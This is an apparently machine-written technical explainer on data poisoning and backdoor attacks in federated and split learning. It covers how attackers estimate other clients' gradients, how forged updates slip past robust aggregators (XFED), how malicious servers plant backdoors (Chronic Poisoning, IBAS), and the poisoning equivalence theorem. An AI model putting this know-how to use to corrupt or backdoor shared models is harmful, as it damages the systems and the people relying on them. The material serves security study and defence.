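# Data poisoning in federated and split learning when the attacker sees only part of the gradients

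## Federated learning, split learning and data poisoning

Federated learning and split learning train one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not pool. The parties may be hospitals whose patient records fall under privacy law, or many phones whose owners do not want to upload everything they type. Each party, called a client, trains on its own data and sends only intermediate results to a server, which combines them or continues the computation.

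In a data poisoning attack, a client damages or steers the shared model by altering the examples or labels it trains on, while otherwise following the protocol. The client sees only part of the training process. It has access to its own data and whatever the server sends it, but not to the other clients' data and usually not to their gradients.

### Gradients and training steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. For each training example, a loss measures how far the network's output is from the label, the answer the example gives as correct. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. The update is w ← w − η·g, where w is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is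 the learning rate, which controls the size of the step.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts w·x. At w = 3, an example with input x = 2 and label 10 gets the prediction 6. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient is 2·(w·x − label)·x = −16, and a step with learning rate 0.05 raises w to 3.8. The prediction is now 7.6, closer to 10. If somebody had changed the label to 0 without touching the training procedure, the gradient at w = 3 would have been +24, and the step would have lowered w to 1.8.

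In practice, each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Backpropagation computes the gradient starting at the loss and moving from the last layer to the first, and split learning depends on this order.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced federated learning and its standard protocol, federated averaging (FedAvg). In each round, the server sends the current global model, with all its parameters, to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client splits its examples into batches, makes one or more passes through them, taking one training step per batch, and sends the resulting model back. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each by the number of examples its client holds.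 The next round's global model is therefore Σ (n_k/n)·w_k, where w_k is the model returned by client k, which holds n_k of the n examples.

In the simplest version, each client takes one gradient step, computed on all its data. The server knows the starting model and the learning rate, so it can work out the gradient from the model the client returns. With more local steps, the client's update (the difference between the model it returns and the one it received) adds up several gradients, each computed at a slightly different model. The extra steps reduce communication, the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with synchronised gradient descent.

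The same paper tested parameter averaging in a small experiment, in which two neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from separate sets of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore gives every client the same starting model in each round, so a malicious client that takes part receives a complete, up-to-date copy of the model it means to attack.

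### Split learning and its variants

Split learning divides a neural network between a client and a server. The client runs the first layers, called the bottom model, and the server runs the later layers, called the top model. The two models meet at the cut layer. In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues developed several versions of this design, which came from Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar.

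1. The client passes a batch of inputs through the bottom model and sends the server the outputs of the cut layer, along with the labels. Many papers call these outputs smashed data or embeddings; a plainer name is cut-layer activations.
2. The server passes the activations through the top model and computes the loss from the predictions and the labels.
3. The server backpropagates from the last layer down to the cut layer and updates the top model. It returns the cut-layer gradient, which records how the loss would change if each activation changed.
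4. The client carries the backpropagation on through the bottom model and updates it.

Step 4 works because of the chain rule. The gradient for the bottom model is the cut-layer gradient multiplied by the rate at which the activations change with the bottom model's parameters, and the client can compute that rate by itself. The client therefore doesn't need the top model, and never receives it. A split-learning client sees much less of the model it is training than a federated client does, and it also does much less computation. For one image classifier trained by 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues put the computation per client at about 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 in federated learning.

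Plain split learning is slow because the clients take turns, leaving all but one idle. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets them train in parallel by borrowing the averaging step from federated learning. All clients run their bottom models at the same time and send their activations to a main server, which processes each client's batch and returns the matching cut-layer gradients. Each client then updates its bottom model and sends it to a second machine, the fed server, which averages the bottom models and sends back the average. In the first variant, V1, the main server also averages its updates to the top model across clients. In V2, it processes the clients one at a time in random order and updates the top model after each. In both variants, a poisoned batch reaches the shared model through the activations that train the top model and through the averaged bottom model.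 *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still describes SplitFed, alongside two newer split-learning methods.

Plain split learning gives the server the labels, and a label such as a diagnosis can be as sensitive as the scan it belongs to. U-shaped split learning keeps the labels on the client, which holds the first and last layers of the model while the server holds the middle. The client sends activations to the server, and the server sends its outputs back. In the protocol that *Split Without a Leak* (2023) describes, the client then finishes the computation and compares the result with its labels, and the gradients follow the same path in reverse. Each training step therefore takes four messages, compared with two in plain split learning. U-shaped clients are attractive to an attacker because they supply the inputs and labels and also compute the loss.

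In the horizontal setting described so far, clients hold different examples with the same features, as when each client of a recommendation system has data on its own users. In the vertical setting, clients hold different features of the same examples. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, give the example of one client that has patients' medical records and another that has the same patients' genetic information. The clients first have to match their records so that each row refers to the same patient in every dataset. Split learning suits this setting well. In an example from Vepakomma and colleagues, a radiology centre and a pathology centre each run their own bottom model, and a diagnosis server concatenates their activations and trains the remaining layers on them. A vertical client contributes only some of each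 example's features and may hold no labels.

### What counts as data poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the usual reference for attack terms. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending the server a malicious update. The federated version is also called a Byzantine attack or a gradient attack. "Gradient attack" is the most descriptive name because the attacker forges the gradient or update, which need not be computed from any data.

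Both attacks reach the server as an update, so they differ in which updates the attacker can produce. In the one-parameter model above, with w = 3 and x = 2, the gradient is 4·(6 − label). If labels must lie between 0 and 10, a client that poisons only labels can produce any gradient from −16 to 24 but no others. These are its attainable gradients. A client that forges its update can send a value outside this range, such as −5,000. It is much less clear how severely data poisoning is restricted in a real network, where the attacker may also choose the inputs.

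Researchers define data poisoning differently. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues define it loosely enough to include altered model parameters, which erases the distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning. Split learning complicates the classification further because a client can also forge activations. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, classifies tampering with exchanged activations and gradients as model poisoning. This seems right, since a forged activation, like a forged gradient, need not come from any input.

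Unlike poisoning, which changes the model, an evasion attack changes only the input. The attacker modifies the input at inference time, when the finished model is in use, so that the model produces a wrong output.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. An availability attack aims to make the model useless on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack aims to cause wrong answers for a few chosen inputs without affecting the others. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker must poison the training data and later place the trigger in an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the input.

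The word "targeted" has a second meaning in work on federated and split learning. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (Zahir Ismail and Shukla, 2023) uses it for an attack that relabels every example of one class as another class, which harms a whole category of inputs. It helps to check which meaning a paper uses before comparing success rates.

Finally, poisoning attacks differ in whether they change the labels. Dirty-label poisoning gives examples wrong labels, most commonly by flipping them from one class to another. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the inputs. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe a classic clean-label method in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. The attacker perturbs an image slightly, so that a person would still agree with its label but the network's internal representation of it moves close to that of a chosen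 target.

When someone can inspect the dataset, dirty-label poisoning is generally easier to detect than clean-label poisoning, because, as Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write, the mismatch between input and label is apparent. In federated learning, only the client sees its data, so a picture of a cat labeled "truck" is as well hidden as a subtle perturbation. The clean-label restriction matters there because, in the vertical setting, another party may hold the labels, and a malicious client may have only its inputs to work with.

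### How the server combines updates

The default aggregation rule is the mean, with or without FedAvg's weights, and it offers no protection against a forged update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious participant can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any value it chooses, provided its own weight is not zero. The attacker subtracts everyone else's contribution and adds the value it wants, so it must know what the others sent to produce that value exactly. Without that knowledge, it can still shift the mean a long way but cannot choose its exact value.

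Robust aggregators are rules for combining clients' updates that limit the influence of outliers. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines two of the most common. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value among the clients' updates for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

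Multi-Krum scores whole updates instead of single entries. Each update's score is its average squared distance to its nearest neighbours among the updates, and the rule averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With n clients, of whom the server assumes at most f are malicious, the neighbours are the n − f closest updates, including the update itself. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *Byzantine Machine Learning* and gave the first proof that the rule is robust. With m = 1, it is plain Krum, which picks a single update. Blanchard and colleagues, who invented Krum, had suggested a slightly different extension that repeatedly picks the best update and removes it from the list.

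Suppose five clients each send a single number. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, whose mean is 1.1. The fifth sends either 50 or −50.

| Rule | Result if the fifth client sends 50 | Result if it sends −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 10.88 | −9.12 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.2 | 0.97 |

An attacker that knew the honest values add up to 4.4 could make the mean exactly −3 by sending −19.4. It could not force the median or the trimmed mean to an arbitrary value in this way, and against either of them sending 5,000 would achieve no more than sending 50. The fifth client can still move the median between 1.0 and 1.1 and the trimmed mean between 0.97 and 1.2 by sending a high or low value. The value need not look suspicious, since 1.5 gives the same results as 50. Poisoned data can also plausibly produce a small push like this in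 a consistent direction over many rounds.

Robust aggregation rules such as the median need a set of comparable updates. The server receives such a set in every round of FedAvg, as does the fed server in SplitFed. In plain split learning, the clients take turns, so there is no averaging step that a server could replace with a median.

### Why the server cannot simply inspect the data

A company that trains on its own servers can search its dataset for mislabelled or odd examples. Federated and split learning are designed for data that cannot go to the server, so the server cannot make this check. Vepakomma and colleagues list the obstacles to pooling health data as lack of trust, privacy rules such as the American HIPAA, and the limits of patient consent. Anyone trying to inspect the data would face the same obstacles. Zahir Ismail and Shukla observe that no component of SplitFed verifies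 the quality of the training data, and the same is true of the other protocols. Asking clients for a sample would not help much, since a malicious client could show clean examples and train on poisoned ones.

The server also cannot easily work backwards from an update to check how it was computed. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the participants cannot check whether an update was computed correctly on real data. The participants could all repeat the calculation on an agreed sample, but this would mean transmitting the data and repeating the heavy computation many times, which defeats the purpose of distributing the work. Even if the server could confirm that a client had computed its update correctly, a data poisoner would pass the check, because it runs the correct computation on poisoned data.

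The server can therefore inspect only the updates, and sometimes it cannot see those either. Some federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that masks each client's update so that the server learns only the combined result. Goldblum and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to screen individual updates for corruption, so secure aggregation protects attackers as well as honest users. Where the updates are visible, the server still has to tell poisoned data from data that is merely unusual. Honest clients often differ a lot from one another, and so their gradients differ too. A hospital that specialises in one rare disease will send updates unlike any other client's, and a filter that removes outliers may remove that hospital's updates first.

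## What the attacker can see and what it can change

Papers on poisoning often describe the attacker's knowledge as "full" or "partial", but they do not all use these terms the same way. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack partial-knowledge if the attacker sees the malicious clients' gradients but not the benign clients'. A split-learning client does not see even all of its own gradients, because it never gets the top model's gradient on its own data. The terms also do not specify what the attacker may send. A client that sees very little may still be free to forge its whole update, and one that sees everything may be able to change only a few training labels.

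It is clearer to describe an attacker's read access (what it can observe of training) separately from its write access (what it can change). The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues similarly lists an attacker's capabilities and knowledge as different dimensions. An attacker has partial gradient access if it can compute or infer some gradients of the current shared model but cannot observe all the gradients that will go into the next update.

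### Read access

| Read access | What the attacker has | What it must estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every client's gradient | All the updates in the current round | At most the server's aggregation rule | The all-knowing attacker of worst-case proofs |
| Global models plus its own gradient | The models the server sends out, and the gradient on its own data | The other clients' current gradients | An ordinary federated client |
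| Model weights plus auxiliary data | The current parameters, and data resembling the honest clients' data | The gradients on the honest clients' data | A contributor of data to a model whose weights it can read |
| The cut-layer gradient only | Its own bottom model and activations, and the gradient that comes back | The top model and its gradients | A split-learning client |
| The architecture only | The number, type and size of the layers | The parameters and every gradient | Someone who plants data before training starts |

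An attacker that sees every client's gradient has full access, and one that knows only the architecture has no access to the target model's gradients. Anything in between is partial gradient access.

The table's rows can overlap, so they are not a strict ranking. A federated client receives the model's weights in each round and can use its own data as auxiliary data, so it usually has the access described in both the second and the third row. Weights plus auxiliary data have their own row because the most relevant experiments on neural networks assume that access. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes an attacker that knows the weights, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule, but never sees the batch of honest examples that its poison will join.

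### Write access

| Write access | What the attacker may submit | Which gradients it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forged gradients | Any update with the right number of entries | Any at all |
| Free inputs and labels | Any numbers as an input, with any label | Those that some conceivable example would produce |
| Bounded inputs | Only valid inputs, or only small changes to real ones | A subset of those |
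| Labels only | Real inputs with false labels | For each input, one gradient per possible label |
| Inputs without labels | Altered inputs whose labels another party holds | Those compatible with labels the attacker cannot set |

Bouaziz and colleagues compared three sets of permitted inputs, which fill the second and third rows of this table. The loosest set allowed images containing any real numbers, the next allowed only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file, and the tightest also required the poison to lie within a small distance of an actual image. Each set contains the next, so each restriction shrinks the range of gradients the attacker can produce. Their images had 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to choose per image. A typical network has far more parameters, so a single image cannot produce most of the gradients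 that a forger could send. Submitting many images at once gives the attacker more freedom.

An attacker that controls only labels has far fewer gradients to choose from. With ten classes, a given image can produce only ten different gradients at the current model, one of which comes from the correct label. Controlling only labels may be weaker or stronger than controlling only inputs, depending on the task, so I would not read the last two rows as a ranking.

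In split learning, an attacker can also forge activations. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) distinguishes attacks that poison a client's local dataset from attacks that alter the activations it sends. Forging activations gives the attacker more freedom than choosing inputs, but less than forging the top model's gradient, which the server still computes. *ZORRO* (2025), a defence for U-shaped split learning, assumes an attacker with about as much write access as a client can have. The attacker can change its data, its training procedure and the layers it holds at both ends of the network.

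Attackers also differ in how often they can change what they contribute. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that researchers usually let a gradient attacker adapt at every step but make a data poisoner prepare its examples once, before training. If the gradient attack does more damage, this may be partly because it had more chances to adapt. They therefore let both attackers recompute their contributions at each step, under the same limit on the share of poisoned contributions.

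### Recovering the other clients' gradients

A federated client never receives the other clients' gradients, but in the simplest protocol it can work out their sum. Suppose the server adds up all the gradients and takes one step with learning rate η. If the client's own gradient is g and the others' gradients add up to G, the new global model is

w_new = w_old − η·(g + G).

The client knows every term except G, so it can rearrange:

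G = (w_old − w_new)/η − g.

For example, a model with two parameters might move from (1.00, 2.00) to (0.90, 2.05) at a learning rate of 0.1. The old model minus the new one is (0.10, −0.05), and dividing by 0.1 gives a total gradient of (1.0, −0.5). If the client sent (0.2, −0.1), the other clients' gradients must add up to (0.8, −0.4).

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) used this subtraction to learn about other participants' data. With two participants, the attacker can isolate the other's gradient on a single batch, but with more it gets only a sum. On image tasks, the attacks lost accuracy with more than about a dozen participants. Poisoning is easier under plain summing or averaging, because the attacker needs to know only the total it has to outweigh, not which client contributed what.

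The counter-gradient attack in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) estimates the other participants' contribution, cancels it and pulls the model towards a target. The attacker needs the learning rates, the last two global models, the target model and its own past updates, which it already has.

The recovered sum is always one round old, because the client must choose its next contribution before it can see what the others send for the new model. In the counter-gradient attack, the client assumes that the sum will stay the same. This is reasonable when the model changes slowly and each client uses all its data, but less so when the clients draw a small random batch each round.

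### When the estimate goes wrong

Real systems depart from the simple protocol in several ways, of which averaging interferes least with working out what the other clients sent. If the server averages the gradients of five clients instead of adding them, the movement in the example implies a mean of (1.0, −0.5) and therefore a total of (5.0, −2.5), so the others sent (4.8, −2.4). The client only needs to know how many clients took part. If the server uses FedAvg's weights, the client instead needs to know its own share of the training examples, and it recovers the others' weighted contribution.

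The gradient is harder to recover from a client's update when the client takes several local steps. *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)* (2023), a paper on reconstructing private data from updates, calculates the number of steps in a round as the client's number of passes times its number of batches. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and five passes takes 60 steps. Dividing its update by 60 times the learning rate gives the average gradient over those steps, which may point in a different direction from the gradient at the starting model. Clients with more data take more steps, so the correct divisor varies between clients.

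An attacker that needs only the other clients' combined update does not have to know the learning rate or the number of steps. Under FedAvg, it can subtract its own weighted model from the new global model to get the weighted sum of the models the other clients returned. It cannot recover individual gradients this way, but it still learns the combined direction of the other clients' updates.

With client sampling, an attacker receives the global model only in rounds when the server picks a client it controls. If the server picks 500 of 50,000 clients each round, a given client takes part about once in 100 rounds. The difference between two successive models it receives therefore combines updates from many rounds and many different clients. If an attacker controls 500 of the 50,000 clients and lets them share what they see, the server will pick at least one of them in about 99% of rounds.

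A server with momentum adds a fraction of its previous step to the current one. Suppose this fraction is 0.9 and the server's previous combined direction was (0.5, 0.5). The (1.0, −0.5) in the example then includes 0.9 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.45, 0.45) from earlier rounds. The clients' total was therefore (0.55, −0.95), and the others sent (0.35, −0.85), quite a different direction from (0.8, −0.4). A client that knows the fraction and has three successive global models can correct for this, at least in this simple form of momentum. Adam, a common training algorithm that also rescales each parameter's step separately, would take more work to undo.

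An unknown learning rate can even reverse the estimate. A client that assumed a rate of 1.0 in the example would calculate a total of (0.10, −0.05). After subtracting its own (0.2, −0.1), it would conclude that the others had sent (−0.1, 0.05), the opposite of the true value. Clients know the rate they use for local training, but the server may apply a second one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes such a global rate, which determines how far the shared model moves towards the average of the local models.

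If the server uses a robust aggregator such as the median, a client can no longer calculate the sum of the clients' updates from the change in the model. Secure aggregation does not prevent this calculation, because the client uses only the combined result that everyone receives.

### What the cut-layer gradient reveals

In split learning, the client cannot subtract successive global models because it never has the whole model. It does get the cut-layer gradient, which Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, write as ∂L/∂z, where L is the loss and z the activations that the client sent. The client also knows how z depends on its input x, since it runs the bottom model itself. The chain rule combines the two:

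∂L/∂x = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z.

The first factor comes from the bottom model and the second from the server. Their product shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the client's input, such as a single pixel.

Suppose the bottom model turns two inputs into the activations z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 3x₂, and the server returns the cut-layer gradient (0.5, −1). The loss gradient for x₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and for x₂ it is 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2.5. Raising x₁ by 0.01 and lowering x₂ by 0.01 would increase the loss by about 0.035. The client can work this out without knowing how many layers the server has or what their parameters are.

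The input gradient holds only for this input and the current model. To learn the gradient at a different input, the client has to submit that input, and the server will normally train on it, so the top model changes before the client receives the next gradient. The client cannot see how its batch changes the top model's parameters. To push those parameters in a chosen direction, an attacker would need to know how their gradient varies with the activations, information that the cut-layer gradient does not include. The attacker can find inputs that the current model gets badly wrong, but those are not necessarily the inputs that do the most harm when the model trains on them.

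In the vertical setting, the returned gradient also depends on the other clients' activations and on labels that the client may not have, although the client can infer some information about those labels from the gradient (label inference). A U-shaped client knows more because it sees the model's predictions for its own examples, but it still has no access to the middle of the network. A SplitFed client can also subtract its own share from the averaged bottom model to recover the others' combined change to those layers, though not to the top model.

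### Filling the gaps with auxiliary data and surrogate models

An attacker can use auxiliary data in place of some of what it cannot see. In the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker computes gradients on its own dataset at the current weights at each step and uses them in place of the honest batch's gradients. The two average gradients will be close if both sets of examples come from the same distribution and there are enough examples. Above a certain point, the size of the auxiliary dataset seemed to matter little. Bouaziz and colleagues left open what happens when its distribution differs from that of the training data.

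That gap is a problem for federated learning, where clients' datasets often differ a lot. For example, a hospital for rare diseases would estimate other hospitals' gradients poorly from its own patients' data. By contrast, Shabbir and colleagues' review reports several attacks on split learning that needed only data with a similar distribution. But many of those attacks aim to reconstruct private data, and an approximation good enough for that may not be good enough for poisoning.

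Auxiliary data can also come with labels, which make it more useful but harder to obtain. The attacker in *SecureSplit* (2026), for example, uses a limited labelled set to infer the labels of the training examples. "Auxiliary data" can therefore mean anything from similar images without labels to labelled examples for the task the server is learning, and attacks that assume labelled examples are considerably less general.

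An attacker that lacks part of the model can train a surrogate for it. A split-learning client with labelled examples can pass them through its bottom model and train a surrogate top model to predict the labels from the activations. It can then test poisoned inputs on the surrogate without sending anything to the server. Khan and Michalas describe such an attack on U-shaped split learning, called AdvUSL, in which the attacker trains a small surrogate on limited labelled data and uses it to plan targeted attacks. An attacker that knows only the architecture can train a surrogate of the whole network on auxiliary data.

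The surrogate has to respond to poison roughly as the real model does. This is more likely if the attacker knows the architecture, the number of classes and the training algorithm. Shabbir and colleagues list all three among their assumptions. The real model also changes during training, so a surrogate that was accurate early on can become outdated. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test their attack with a surrogate and name such a test as future work.

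Surrogates are better suited to data poisoning than to forging gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that swapping neurons in a network changes its parameters but not the function it computes. Two networks can therefore behave identically while the same entry in their gradients refers to different neurons. This means a gradient computed on a separately trained surrogate may be meaningless if the attacker sends it to the real model. A poisoned image doesn't refer to any particular parameter, so the attacker can at least try it on both models.

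### XFED, an attacker that sees very little

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests how effective an attack can be when the attacker sees only what an ordinary client sees. Each malicious client knows its own data and training code and the sequence of global models. It cannot see other clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule, and it cannot communicate with the other malicious clients. It still has the highest level of write access, because it can forge its update.

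The client first computes the honest update u from its own data, then adds a push of size μ in a harmful direction. In the more effective of the two versions, this direction is exactly opposite to u, so the client sends

u − μ·u/‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. If u is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with μ = 7 the client sends (−1.2, −1.6). A μ below 5 would only have shortened the honest update. Above 5, the update points backwards.

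The attacker needs a μ large enough to do damage but small enough to pass as normal variation between clients. Earlier attacks measured this variation from several clients' updates, which XFED's attacker does not have. XFED's attacker instead uses the changes in the global model from one round to the next. For each parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds a multiple of their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ. Mouri and colleagues reason that, after enough rounds, honest clients' models differ from one another about as much as successive global models do.

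This guess at the spread of honest updates is rough, but it worked well in the experiments. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20% of clients malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by about 81 percentage points under plain averaging and about 12 points under the median and Multi-Krum. It did the least damage against FLTrust, a defence in which the server keeps a small trusted dataset and compares updates with it.

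Most of the datasets in these tests were spread evenly across clients, so a malicious client's own honest update was already representative of everyone else's. Each attacker was also helped by many other malicious clients, though they did not communicate. Mouri and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) for the argument that coordinating many compromised devices is costly and risks detection. XFED removes the need for coordination but still requires many devices. In a system with a million participants, 20% is 200,000 devices, all running the same malware. XFED is good evidence that an attacker needs little read access if it can forge updates on that scale. It doesn't show how well a malicious client with the same view would do if it could change only its data.

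### The reverse case: a malicious server

A malicious server in split learning has roughly the opposite powers. It runs the top model, sees the activations and usually the labels, and can return any cut-layer gradient, but it cannot change the client's inputs or read the bottom model. *Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is enough to plant a backdoor. The server trains a surrogate bottom model on a small dataset of its own, in which some images carry a trigger, and then returns gradients that push the client's bottom model to produce similar activations. With 500 server images for MNIST, the backdoor worked in 92.8% of cases, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.1% to 94.3%. With 2,500 for CIFAR-10, it worked in 91.8% of cases, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 88.2%. The server's images came from the same dataset as the clients', which is about the best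 auxiliary data an attacker could have. *IBAS* (Xi, Peng and Tang, 2025) alters the gradients less directly. Its server trains a "parrot model" to imitate the client's activations, then replaces some of the incoming activations and labels with poisoned ones, so that backpropagation produces gradients that plant the backdoor in the client's model. Other malicious servers, covered in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), forge gradients to reconstruct the client's private inputs. All these servers have partial gradient access, since they never see the gradient of the bottom model's parameters, but they are not data poisoners, because they manipulate the gradient returned to the client and leave the client's examples unchanged.

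## When poisoned data can match any forged gradient

In a single round, a client that forges its update can choose from more updates than one that poisons its data. But Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for one family of models, if a forger can steer the global model to a chosen target, some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

### The theorem

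The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a model of its own as well as sharing the global one. An autocomplete system, for example, could learn one person's vocabulary while drawing on what everyone else types. If w is the global model and v_k is client k's own model, training minimises

Σ L_k(v_k) + Σ R(w, v_k).

L_k is the loss of client k's model on client k's data. R is a regulariser, here a penalty that grows as a client's model moves away from the global one. The penalty keeps a client's model close to the global one when the client has little data, but has little effect when the client has a lot.

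The theorem covers three regularisers, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

- squared L2: λ·‖w − v‖²
- L2: λ·‖w − v‖
- smooth L2: λ·√(1 + ‖w − v‖²), which is close to plain L2 at large distances but has no sharp corner at zero

In each round, the server sends out w, and each client k updates its own model v_k and returns the gradient of its penalty with respect to w. For a squared L2 penalty, this gradient is 2λ(w − v_k). The server sums the gradients and takes a gradient step on w. A client's data therefore affects the server's update only through v_k.

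Suppose that every loss is convex, the learning rate is constant, and the system has a property called local PAC* learning, explained below. Fix the other clients' datasets and pick any target model. Then the following two statements are either both true or both false:

1. The attacker can send forged gradients that settle down to a limit and make the global model converge to the target.
2. For every distance ε > 0, however small, there is a dataset on which the attacker can train honestly and that puts the final global model within ε of the target.

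The theorem compares only the end points of training and sets no limit on the size of the dataset. The server also restricts the forger by ignoring any gradient that no client model could produce. Squared L2 regularisation allows every gradient, but under the other two regularisers the server ignores any gradient longer than λ.

### From a forged gradient to a dataset

The proof uses an intermediate step, the model attack, in which a client makes up a model and then reports honest gradients for it. For example, suppose four honest clients have one-parameter models, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and so much data that these models no longer move. With squared L2 and λ = 1, the global model settles at their mean, 1.1. A fifth client wants it to settle at −3.

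At w = −3, the honest gradients add up to 2 × (4 × (−3) − 4.4) = −32.8. The global model can stay there only if the attacker's gradient is +32.8, so a successful forger's gradients must converge to that value.

The attacker now needs a model v that would produce this gradient without forgery. Solving 2 × (−3 − v) = 32.8 gives v = −19.4. The same value forced the plain mean to −3 in the earlier five-client example, because under squared L2 the global model is the mean of the clients' models.

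Finally, the attacker needs data that trains its model to −19.4. It can label random inputs with the made-up model, so that an input of 1 gets the label −19.4 and an input of 0.5 gets −9.7. The regulariser pulls the attacker's model back towards the global one, so a small dataset leaves it short of −19.4. If every input is 1 and each example's loss is half the squared error, the global model ends at −2.43 with 10 examples, −2.94 with 100 and −2.99 with 1,000.

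The general proof follows the same steps, but Farhadkhani and colleagues also had to show that a small error in the attacker's model causes only a small error in the global model. The converse is easy to prove because a client that could poison its data can instead compute the model this data would produce and send the corresponding gradients.

### What the premises rule out

A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the gradient of a convex loss is zero at some point, that point is a global minimum. This is why making the gradients cancel at −3 was enough in the example. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses. A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, so even if a poisoned dataset creates one at the target, training may stop at another.

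The theorem assumes a constant learning rate so that the gradients must cancel if the global model stops moving. If the rate shrinks quickly enough, the model can stop before the gradients cancel, and the forger's last gradient no longer shows what the poisoned data has to balance. The theorem also excludes forgers whose gradients never settle. A client that keeps the model oscillating may ruin it without having a target, and the proof does not provide a dataset that would do the same.

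Local PAC* learning means that a client can bring its trained model as close as it likes to a preferred model, with probability as close to 1 as desired, by labelling enough examples with the preferred model. This holds even if the labels contain some noise, and whatever data the other clients submit. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk indicates that the definition sets no limit on the data or computation needed. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have this property if the inputs are random, bounded and vary in every direction. With more examples, the pull towards the preferred model grows faster than the noise and eventually outweighs the regulariser.

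This property is reasonable in a personalised system, because an honest client that contributes a lot of data should get a model that suits it. But the attacker exploits the same property when training its own model to −19.4.

The property depends on summing the losses of a client's examples. If the system averages them instead, extra examples don't increase the client's weight, and the global model in the example stays at about −0.48 however many copies the attacker adds, although the attacker could still compensate with a more extreme label. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that summing is also the better design. They trained classifiers on images of clothes with 60% of the labels randomised, giving one client 60,000 images and ten others 10 each. The large client's linear model was 80% accurate with summed losses and 58% with averaged losses.

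Ordinary federated learning, which trains one model for everyone, corresponds roughly to an infinitely large λ. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to this case because it assumes a fixed λ, and the attacker needs more data to hold its own model in place as λ grows. But for a single convex model trained on everyone's data, Suya and colleagues had already shown in 2021 how to reach a target model by injecting many examples.

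Papers that cite the result sometimes omit these conditions. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, describe data poisoning and model poisoning as equivalent, with a recipe for converting any attack of one kind into the other, but don't mention convexity. By contrast, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, restrict the equivalence to personalised linear and logistic regression and list convexity among its assumptions.

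### Neural networks and the last layer

Besides lacking convexity, neural networks generally lack local PAC* learning. Swapping neurons gives many different sets of parameters that fit the same data equally well, so no amount of data can make the client's model converge to one particular set. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that one could instead define the preferred model by the function it computes, but they did not prove a theorem for that version.

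The theory essentially applies if the clients train only the last layer of a network whose other layers are pretrained and frozen. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the last layer is a linear classifier on these embeddings. But the construction specifies only an embedding, so the attacker must still find an image that produces it.

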